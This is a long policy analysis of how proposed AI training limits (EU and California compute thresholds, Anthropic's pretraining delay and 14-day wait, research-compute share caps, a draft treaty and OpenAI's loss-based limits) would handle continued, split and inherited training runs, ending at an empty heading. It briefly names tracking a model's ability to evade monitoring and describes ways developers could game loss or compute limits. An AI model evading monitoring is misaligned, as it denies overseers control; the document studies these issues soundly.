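Suppose a company begins pretraining a model in September 2026, uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in December. From March 1 to April 29, 2027, it continues training from the final checkpoint at a steady rate, adding 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It releases the new version in May.

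In the EU, the company would have notified the Commission before pretraining began, because it expected total training compute to be eight times the threshold. The continuation belongs to the same model, so it requires no second notification, but the company has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

Under California's SB 53, the December version is not a frontier model. The continuation brings total compute to 1.1 × 10^26, passing the threshold around April 10. If the company intended to reach that total when it resumed training, the law covers it from March 1, and its report is due before the May release. If it had planned the continuation all along, it arguably initiated the training of a frontier model in September 2026.

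Suppose an unrelated company does the second part. Its 3 × 10^25 is 37.5% of the original, so it becomes a provider in the EU and has to notify. If it added only 2.5 × 10^25, or 31%, it would not meet the EU test. But the total would still be 1.05 × 10^26, which is enough to meet California's threshold if the company has to count the original run.

Under either law, a regulator would have a usable compute total for the first company's model. But if the California threshold became a size ceiling, set at 10^26 FLOP for 2026 and 2 × 10^26 for 2027, the regulator would also need a rule for dating the model, which neither law provides. At 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the model would exceed the 2026 ceiling if dated to the start of the original pretraining, but would use just over half the 2027 ceiling if dated to the May release.

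## Dates and periods in voluntary and proposed limits on AI development

Pledges and proposals from 2026 come closer than the laws do to assigning a date to a model. Anthropic has postponed the start of one training run and promised to wait after others end, and outside groups have proposed limits on how AI companies divide their computing power over time. Each of these measures relies on a date or a period that would be hard to apply to some long or continued runs, though none is a periodic compute allowance.

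### Postponing the start of a run

Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's delay applies to the model's pretraining, while other research and development continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Developers normally train smaller models before a large run to test the data and settings, so a company could do much of the work on a January model in November and December. If those tests counted as the start of the run, almost every run would start months earlier than people assume.

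A better test of when a run began is the first update to the weights that end up in the finished model. This excludes small test models, because the developer discards their weights, and the date of the first update can be checked in a log. But the test gives odd results for continued models. Suppose a company spends November and December continuing to pretrain an old base, then in January resumes from the result under the new model's name. The company would say the run began in January, but by this test it began at least two months earlier, and arguably when the old base's training did. A pledge to postpone pretraining therefore has to cover continued pretraining of existing models, above some minimum that lets small tests go ahead.

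A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. The answer depends on what Anthropic had planned before it decided to wait, which the dates don't show. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, which is some evidence that it is serious. But it hasn't promised to use less compute, and the pledge doesn't limit the size or length of the run once it begins.

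*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or began using one internally. A company might argue that a model isn't new if it continues training an existing one, and so needs no assessment when that training starts. Internal use would still trigger an assessment in some of these cases, but only after the training had happened.

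### Waiting after training ends

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes his suggestion that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggested nine months.

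These waiting periods restrict what a company does with a model and do not limit training compute. A training run that continues past New Year causes no difficulty, because only its last day matters. But a model in continuous use may have no obvious last day of training.

The 14 days in Anthropic's pledge begin "after training", so on a literal reading the pledge doesn't cover a checkpoint that the company uses for research during the run. A model could help write its successor's code throughout months of reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project's version avoids this, because an unfinished model doesn't qualify.

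Further training raises the question of whether a new checkpoint restarts the waiting period. For example, a company under a 60-day wait might finish a model on January 1, 2027, and further-trained versions on January 31 and March 2.

| Version finished | Usable for research if all versions share the first date | Usable if each version has its own date |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | March 2 | March 2 |
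| January 31 | March 2 | April 1 |
| March 2 | March 2 | May 1 |

If all versions share one date, the wait has no effect after March 2, and the company can use each new version the day it is finished. If each version has its own date, the company always has a model to work with, but that model is at least 60 days old. A third option is to apply the 60-day wait to the product as a whole and restart it with every update. A product updated monthly would then never complete the wait, so the company would have a reason to stop updating it.

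Separate dates look like the best of these options, but they can delay the use of safety fixes. If the company fixes a safety fault in the January version, it has to keep using the faulty version for research until the corrected one has waited 60 days. An exemption for small changes would help, provided the regulator counted those changes cumulatively.

Amodei's proposal in effect already exempts smaller improvements, because the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". How much this exempts depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Suppose "significantly" means five points on some capability index, and each monthly version gains two points. If each version were compared with the one before, none would ever have to wait, although a year of updates would add 24 points. The comparison should instead be with the last version that completed a wait.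 In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait by assuming that it applied to every incremental improvement, and he called that assumption generous.

### Capping the share of compute used for research

Dean and Larsen's proposal limits compute as companies use it. An AI company would disclose how it divides its compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the company would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, this research falls from 64% of the company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They assume a cap of 15% when they estimate the effect.

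This accrual rule sets its limit as a percentage, so a run from December to January needs no special treatment. Splitting a run into several declared projects doesn't avoid the cap, because the cap covers all work with any positive effect on capabilities, including experiments, data generation and training. Dean and Larsen admit that this definition has many edge cases.

The rule still needs a compliance period. If the 15% cap applies to a yearly average, a company can use 60% of its compute for capabilities research in one quarter and none in the other three. Applying the cap every two weeks would prevent this. A disclosure schedule doesn't set the compliance period, since a company could publish figures every two weeks but only have to meet the cap over the year.

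A share cap would also make large runs longer. A run that needs a company's entire stock of chips for 60 days would take 60 / 0.15 = 400 days at 15%, or 800 days if half of the permitted research compute went to experiments. Few companies would wait that long. They would probably train smaller models or continue from old checkpoints, and any large run that went ahead would cross at least one New Year. Another, stricter option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of compute to outside customers and 25% to safety work whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else, and the same run would take 1,200 days.

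However, a percentage cap allows more compute as a company adds chips. A company that doubles its stock of chips may use twice as much compute for capabilities research, and the 400-day run becomes a 200-day run. Like any accrual rule, the cap would also need a separate size ceiling to limit very large models.

Under the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's activities, and the government might require, for example, less than 1% existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) per month. A risk of 1% per month compounds to about 11% over a year, so whoever sets such a limit has to consider how long it will last. A long training run would be hard to assess because most of its risk may come from what the company does with the finished model. The assessors would have to decide whether to count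 that risk during the months of training or only once the model was in use.

### A fixed ceiling on training

Dean and Larsen see their cap as a way to gain time for a more durable measure. They name as one candidate the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement, the treaty by Scher and colleagues discussed earlier. Its ceilings of 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 10^23 for post-training don't rise every year, so a run from December to January faces the same limit throughout. Permitted runs would also be short on large clusters. The 10,000 A100 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine days.

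The draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters. The definition covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sets no length of pause that ends a run. The difficult cases come from the much lower limit on post-training.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, stops, and resumes four months later with another 3 × 10^23 on general text. If the second part is still pretraining, the total of 9 × 10^23 is legal, but if it is post-training, it is three times the post-training limit. The draft's test is whether the model has already been adapted to particular tasks, so the second part seems to count as pretraining if the developer resumes from the original checkpoint. It would count as post-training if the developer resumed from a version already fine-tuned as a chatbot. The same amount of computing could therefore be legal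 or illegal depending on the checkpoint used. This problem is absent only for models that predate the treaty, because any further training of them is post-training.

### How much time the measures would gain

Staff at the AI Futures Project, a group that favors slowing down AI development, have published estimates for four of these measures. Lifland says his estimates are highly uncertain.

| Measure | What it dates | Estimated median or rough delay |
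|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Start | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Completion | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | Completion | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
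| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Use over time | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI-driven progress |

The six-week postponement has the smallest effect because Anthropic postpones only one run and continues its other research. Similarly, a start-date rule that pushed a run from December to January would change which limit applied to that run, but the chips would do other work in the meantime.

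Häggström, who finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate, estimates a longer total delay from the 14-day wait than Lifland does. He assumes that six more generations of models will appear before humans lose control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. Lifland's estimates are probably closer, since a company can continue research with its older models while a new one waits, but a shorter delay strengthens Häggström's complaint. He also objects that Amodei wants the longer wait as law but won't adopt it alone, and argues that a company on course for catastrophe should delay regardless of what its competitors do.

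Lifland welcomes waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate from there. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that if those practices are themselves far from good enough, staying ahead to promote them isn't worthwhile. When Anthropic called earlier for a global mechanism to slow AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

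The case against stopping rests partly on competition. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits in medicine and elsewhere are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when a careful company builds powerful AI first and 60% when a rival does, the careful company lowers that chance by stopping alone.

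That argument depends on the rival reaching the same point anyway. It has more force against a unilateral halt than against a rule for all US companies, and the AI Futures Project replies that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, which would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. A separate objection, that any slowdown sacrifices benefits, applies more to some of these measures than to others. A waiting period still lets a company sell its new model on the first day, and Dean and Larsen's cap shifts computing power toward serving customers. A postponed run or a low fixed ceiling keeps better models from customers altogether.

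### Limiting prediction error instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that needs no total of training compute at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by their pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token), summed over all n tokens

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half.

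Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

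OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, models would cross Pachocki's window in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the older rate. Limits set by calendar year could go out of date very quickly at the newer rate, which is a good reason to tie each limit to a milestone instead.

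A loss limit removes several of the counting problems. Splitting a run in two doesn't change the finished model's loss. If a developer continues from an old checkpoint, the measured loss already reflects the earlier training, regardless of who did it or when. The regulator can test a merged model directly, without tracing which models it came from to avoid counting the base twice, and can test a student model without tracing its teacher's compute. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model within the same compute cap. The commentator Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers loss to compute alone for that reason.

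A run that crosses from one limit to the next is also fairly easy to handle by applying the running-total rule to loss instead of compute. The developer pauses the run at the current limit and resumes it when the group meets the milestone. But if the limits changed on fixed dates, the developer would again gain from finishing in January instead of December.

Comparing companies takes more care because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any limit on loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would largely correct for this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

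They worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite even if it is otherwise capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether an unusual choice of training data is cheating at all. Kaplan raised the same objection in his reply, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), arguing that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model.

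The larger gap is reinforcement learning, which doesn't change this measure. A developer at the limit could keep training an old base model this way for years, and the scores of o1 and o3 show how much that can improve a model. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic's own experience gives some support to Kaplan's worry that such a limit would encourage riskier training. The company has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

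Even if unused allowances cannot be carried forward, researchers can keep discovering better training methods while the loss limit holds and save them for later. These improvements could produce a sudden jump when the limit loosens or a company breaks it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, so the improvements might accumulate quickly. A compute cap has the same problem. Larsen and colleagues still support the loss limit because a delay is useful even if part of it is lost later, but they would much prefer to combine it with a limit on research into pretraining methods.

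Kaplan would also track three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these with Amodei's waiting period. A capability score could determine when a model is "significantly" better and the waiting period applies. This would be better than leaving the word undefined, but the company would have to test every updated version.

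## How long training lasts and how often models share a base

Under a periodic cap, these problems arise more often when training runs are long relative to the compliance period. A two-week run would rarely span two compliance periods if the cap were annual, but almost every three-month run would if the cap were quarterly.

### The length of large runs

Epoch AI lists training times for notable models published between 2010 and July 2025. Six of them used more than 10^25 FLOP, and each took about three months to train.

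| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

The average training time is 95 days. Grok 3 used about 30 times as much compute as Mistral Large but trained for two weeks less, so xAI reached the larger total by using more computing power. Some smaller models took longer to train, such as Falcon-180B, which took 180 days.

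Training runs have become longer since 2020. GPT-3, published that year, took 15 days. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it appeared, and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. The six runs in the table don't show that growth, which would have taken training time from GPT-4's 95 days to about 180 by the time of Grok 3. Six runs are a small sample, and companies choose which durations to publish, but three months still seems a better guess for a large run than a figure extrapolated from the trend. That guess is becoming outdated, since the table contains no model from 2026.

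### Why very long runs make little sense

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a run that begins later can overtake one that began earlier. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a deadline D, and has to keep the chips and methods it starts with. Let h be the continuous yearly rate at which those chips and methods improve. A run that starts at time s then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

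F(s) = e^(hs) × (D − s)

What a training run achieves by deadline D is proportional to e^(hs) × (D − s), where s is the start time and h is the rate at which chips and methods improve. The first factor is the quality of the chips and methods available at the start, and the second is the time left to use them. The derivative with respect to s is e^(hs) × [h(D − s) − 1], which equals zero when D − s = 1/h. The best length for a run is therefore 1/h, however far away the deadline is.

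*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post that goes through this derivation, uses h = 0.281 for hardware, so on hardware progress alone no run should last longer than 42.6 months. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute worth three times as much, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Together that is a 4.05-fold annual improvement, so h = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.40, and the limit, 1/h, falls to 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

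At that rate, waiting one month makes each remaining day of training about 12% more productive. A developer with 12 months left loses a twelfth of its time by waiting but makes 3% more progress overall. With five months left, it loses a fifth of its time and makes 10% less progress.

If budgets are rising, a developer that waits can also buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a six-month limit on training runs in its most aggressive scenario. Epoch AI now puts less weight on rising budgets, because a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run.

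Actual large runs have stayed well below the upper limit this argument gives. Competition between products probably explains part of the gap, since a company that trains for eight months has nothing new to sell in the meantime. On Epoch AI's trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If a cap slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year while hardware kept improving at today's rate, the longest sensible training run would be about 17 months, and a run of that length always crosses at least one New Year. If AI systems instead raised algorithmic progress to sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit would fall to just under six months.

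The limit also depends on the assumption that a developer has to keep its original methods. A developer that continues from a checkpoint can use new data, newer chips and at least some newer methods for the rest of the training, so the limit is weak evidence of how long a family of models can go on accumulating compute.

### How many runs would cross a boundary

A run of length d crosses the end of a period of length P if it starts in the period's last d days. If start dates are spread evenly across the period, a run shorter than P has a probability of d/P of crossing a boundary. A longer run always crosses at least one. In both cases, the average number of boundaries crossed is d/P.

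| Length of run | Chance of crossing a year-end | Chance of crossing a quarter-end | Average number of quarter-ends crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (GPT-3) | 4% | 16% | 0.2 |
| 58 days (the December run in the first example) | 16% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 95 days (average of the six large runs) | 26% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 180 days (Falcon-180B) | 49% | 100% | 2.0 |
| 262 days (the 8.6-month limit) | 72% | 100% | 2.9 |

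About a quarter of large training runs would span more than one compliance period if periods were annual, and practically all would if they were quarterly. A regulator that chose quarterly periods would have to treat such runs as the normal case.

The number of runs these shares represent depends on how many large models developers train. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers would release 14 to 16 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. If each took 95 days to train, about four training runs a year would cross New Year. The number of pretraining runs may be lower, because several released models can come from the same run.

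Four cases a year is a small workload, but they would involve a great deal of compute. Kumar and Manning calculate that in 2023 about 90% of the training compute behind notable released models went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest, Gemini Ultra. Gemini Ultra alone accounted for more than a third of the total. A mistake about one such run could therefore matter more than mistakes about hundreds of small ones.

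The chance that a company has a large run in progress at midnight on December 31 depends on how much of the year it spends on large runs. Two consecutive 95-day runs take up 190 days, so the chance is about even. A company that always starts its next large run as soon as the last one ends will have a run in progress at the end of every year.

These figures apply to developers that schedule training without regard to the boundary between compliance periods. If the compute cap rises from one period to the next, assigning runs by start date would make runs that cross the boundary rarer, while assigning them by completion date would make such runs more common.

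### Families of models with one base

Even if every run fitted inside one period, many models would still contain compute from an earlier period. Figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek illustrate this. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after pretraining a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which works out to 54 days.

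R1 followed in January 2025, built on V3's pretrained base. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 after pretraining the same base on another 840 billion tokens. This took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the compute used for the original pretraining. All of V3's pretraining took place before 2025, so an annual spending cap for 2025 would have counted none of it toward V3.1. Under a size ceiling that counted only new compute, V3.1 would have qualified as a very small model.

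OpenAI does not publish this kind of family tree. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the company's models as modifications of one another in a "giant dependency graph" and gives a best guess at its shape. It counts GPT-4.1 as a separate base model, but some other observers think OpenAI built it on GPT-4o's base model.

The pretraining losses published in 2026 give better evidence. GPT-4o (May 2024) and o1 (December 2024) both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 (April 2025) has 0.902, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures. Yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index. The simplest explanation is that all three models share a base and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference. If so, most of o3's pretraining took place in 2024 or earlier.

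Comparing two models' losses doesn't establish whether they share a base. Models pretrained separately could happen to predict text equally well, and models with the same base can have different losses because continued pretraining normally lowers a model's loss.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a loss of 0.279, although their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Fable 5 (June 2026) both have a loss of 0.250. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company.

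| Likely family | Release dates | Evidence of a shared base | Public information on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, R1, V3.1 | December 2024 to August 2025 | DeepSeek's own documentation | Enough to calculate pretraining and the V3.1 continuation |
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | Nearly equal losses | An outside estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | Equal losses | No company figures |
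| Mythos Preview, Fable 5 | April to June 2026 | Equal losses | No figure for either model |

The first three families all have releases on both sides of a New Year. 机器之心 gives losses for ten released Claude models, and five of those losses match another model's to three decimal places. This is a rough count from a selected list, but it suggests that regulators enforcing an annual cap would have to deal with inherited compute at least as often as with runs that cross New Year.

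Some later 2026 models may be continuations too. Fable 5.1 has a loss of 0.248 and Fable 5.2 has 0.237. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining, and that OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining their older bases. He also thinks Opus 5.0 may have been an earlier checkpoint from the training that led to Opus 5.5.

These are an outsider's inferences from a chart. If they are right, Anthropic has been selling successive checkpoints of one long training effort, and it would be hard to say when that effort ended. Under a completion-date rule, a regulator would have to choose one of the releases as the end, while a running total could continue through all of them.

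### Anthropic's figures and outside estimates

Kaplan disclosed in December that most 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. These include some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that many had used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

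Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to capability than larger runs have. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even with no limits on its internal research. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a spending cap could slow such a developer, but a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on run size would not.

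The disclosure also shows the risk of setting a cap from outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the number of chips and assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of the 8-bit arithmetic he had assumed before. Together, these changes cut his compute estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

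Suppose a regulator had used the first guess to set a ceiling of 3 × 10^26, intending to hold Anthropic at its existing size. Anthropic could have made its models four times larger before reaching the ceiling. At the historical growth rate of about fourfold a year, that would take a year, and until then the period a run belonged to would not matter. An estimate that was too low could put existing models over the ceiling on the first day.

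A regulator might instead tie the ceiling to the largest known run. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fifth of that, so a ceiling at Grok 4's level would restrict xAI long before it restricted Anthropic. Kumar and Manning find that thresholds set relative to the largest run capture a more stable number of models each year than fixed thresholds. But if the estimate for the largest run is wrong, every developer's limit is wrong by the same factor.

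Kaplan's figure may not cover the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable. For models that reuse an older base, its meaning also depends on whether Anthropic included the base's compute. If three successive models in a lineage each added 4 × 10^25, all three would be below 10^26 by new compute, but the third would have a lineage total of at least 1.2 × 10^26.

### Training that leaves no public record

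The disclosure covers only released models, but Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased ones, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is the strongest Anthropic uses internally, and it scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model. Before the companies published these charts, a regulator relying on public databases could not have assigned any of these four unreleased models to a compliance period.

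Models can also be released some time after they are trained. The August model had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. Whether or not the two models are related, Anthropic had a base of that quality before it sold one. If compliance periods are quarterly, a rule that dates models by release could assign such a model to a period one quarter too late.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it shows when models improved but not how much computation each improvement took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but wished the company had plotted loss against training FLOP.

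Abandoned runs are even harder to see because they leave no model to list. Kumar and Manning had to assume a split of companies' compute for 2025 and 2026, with 40% going to training released models and 60% to everything else, including experiments and serving customers. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that 60% went to large runs that failed.

Restarts can add compute to a successful run that outsiders' estimates miss. If training goes wrong and the developer returns to a checkpoint from a week earlier, its chips repeat a week of work, which is about 7% of the compute in a 95-day run. Outsiders usually estimate compute from the final model's size and token count, which the restart would not change. The discarded week would count toward a spending cap but not toward the model's lineage compute. If the failure came in late December, the original work and its repetition could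 fall in different years.

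## Experiments on continuing, branching and merging training

The need for rules on continued and divided training depends partly on how much capability a developer loses by training that way. If dividing a run ruined the model, no developer would do it to get around a cap, and regulators could ignore the possibility.

Pausing a training run has almost no downside. A developer can save the weights and the state of the optimizer (the running statistics it uses to adjust the weights) and later resume the same computation where it stopped. The harder cases are changing the data, extending a run past its planned end, and training parts of a model separately.

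### Continuing a finished model

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) trained models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection from 2020, and then on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection. For comparison, they trained models of both sizes from scratch on the two collections mixed together. Both methods used 600 billion tokens in total, so the comparison isolates the effect of splitting training into two stages.

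| Training | Average loss, 405 million parameters | Average loss, 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First 300 billion tokens only | 2.44 | 1.99 |
| Continued on new text only | 2.47 | 1.99 |
| Continued, with 5% old text mixed in | 2.37 | 1.89 |
| From scratch on everything | 2.35 | 1.87 |

Compared with stopping after the first collection, training the larger model from scratch on all the text lowered the loss by 0.12. Continuing training lowered it by 0.10, but only because the researchers mixed in some old text. Without it, the model forgot roughly as much of the first collection as it learned of the second.

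They also tried a bigger change with the smaller model, from English to 200 billion tokens of German. When 25% of the text was old, the continued model matched one trained from scratch on both languages, with a loss of 1.75. With no old text, its loss was 2.34.

These tests may slightly overstate the disadvantage of continuing, because the researchers reset the optimizer between the two stages. They did so because people who download an open model often don't get the optimizer's state. The original developer has it and can avoid the reset.

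A developer that already has the first model can update it with 300 billion more tokens of training, while starting again takes 600 billion. An annual cap on compute use would therefore encourage developers to continue old models. A limit on each model's total training compute, including the compute used to train its predecessors, would treat the two methods equally because the totals are the same.

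### Why the learning rate used to fix the end of a run

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Large steps make fast progress but overshoot the best settings, so developers reduce the rate toward the end, and the loss drops as they do. For years the standard method was the cosine schedule. After a short warmup, the rate follows

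η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) × [1 + cos(πt/T)]

where t is the number of steps so far and T is the planned length of the run. Because T affects the rate at every step, the developer has to choose the end of the run at the beginning.

Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found that a cosine learning-rate schedule produces the best model for a given training length when it is planned for that length. If a developer stops a longer schedule early, the learning rate is still too high. Training past the end of a schedule leaves the rate too low for the model to learn much, and raising it again makes the loss jump. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) likewise reports that resumed cosine runs do worse than runs planned at the full length, so a regulator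 could once have treated the end of the schedule as the end of the run.

That no longer works well, because developers can keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final "cooldown". Hägele and colleagues compared this method with cosine schedules on a model with 210 million parameters and found almost identical losses. With 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark scores were 46.2 and 46.3, and performance also matched in a run of 460 billion tokens. Their test with 8 billion parameters had similar results but was very short, at 12 billion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the constant-rate schedule the emerging standard for pretraining.

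With a constant learning rate, a developer can decide in mid-December whether to finish a model that month or keep training into January. A rule that assigns a run to the period in which it ends would then be easy to game, because moving the end date does little harm to the model.

The method also makes it harder to tell which models are related. Suppose a developer spends the last 10% of each model's training on the cooldown. It releases a model trained with 1.0 units of compute, then returns to the checkpoint at 0.9, before the cooldown, and continues training to produce a second model with a total of 2.0. The second model doesn't descend from the released weights, but the two models share the first 0.9 units of training. A regulator that checked only whether the second model started from the released one would wrongly treat them as unrelated.

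The developer has used 2.1 in total, including the first cooldown, which contributed nothing to the second model. If it then released models with lineage compute of 3.0 and 4.0 in the same way, it would use 4.6 in total, 15% more than the last model's lineage compute. A spending cap would count the extra 0.6.

Newer experiments suggest that developers may not need the cooldown either. Hägele and colleagues had tried averaging the weights from recent steps instead, which helped but didn't fully match a cooldown. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, got better results by averaging over a window that grows as the run goes on. They trained models of 150 million and 300 million parameters on up to about 96 billion tokens each. At each size, a single open-ended run came close to matching a series of cosine runs, each tuned for its own length. The researchers chose the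 settings that tracked the cosine runs best, which favors the method, but settings chosen early in the runs also stayed close until the end.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, 2026) average the last four checkpoints of a run that trains a model to handle long texts at a constant learning rate. They also give a formula that accurately predicted the progress of a 1.22-billion-parameter model over about 100 billion tokens of this training. Such a run has no natural stopping point, and its developer can forecast how much another month of training would improve the model.

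Keeping the learning rate constant may still give slightly worse results. Simulations in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) suggest that, with a perfectly tuned starting rate, lowering the rate steadily through the whole run works best. But the measured differences are so small that they would hardly deter a developer who wants to work around a cap.

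### When an old base stops helping

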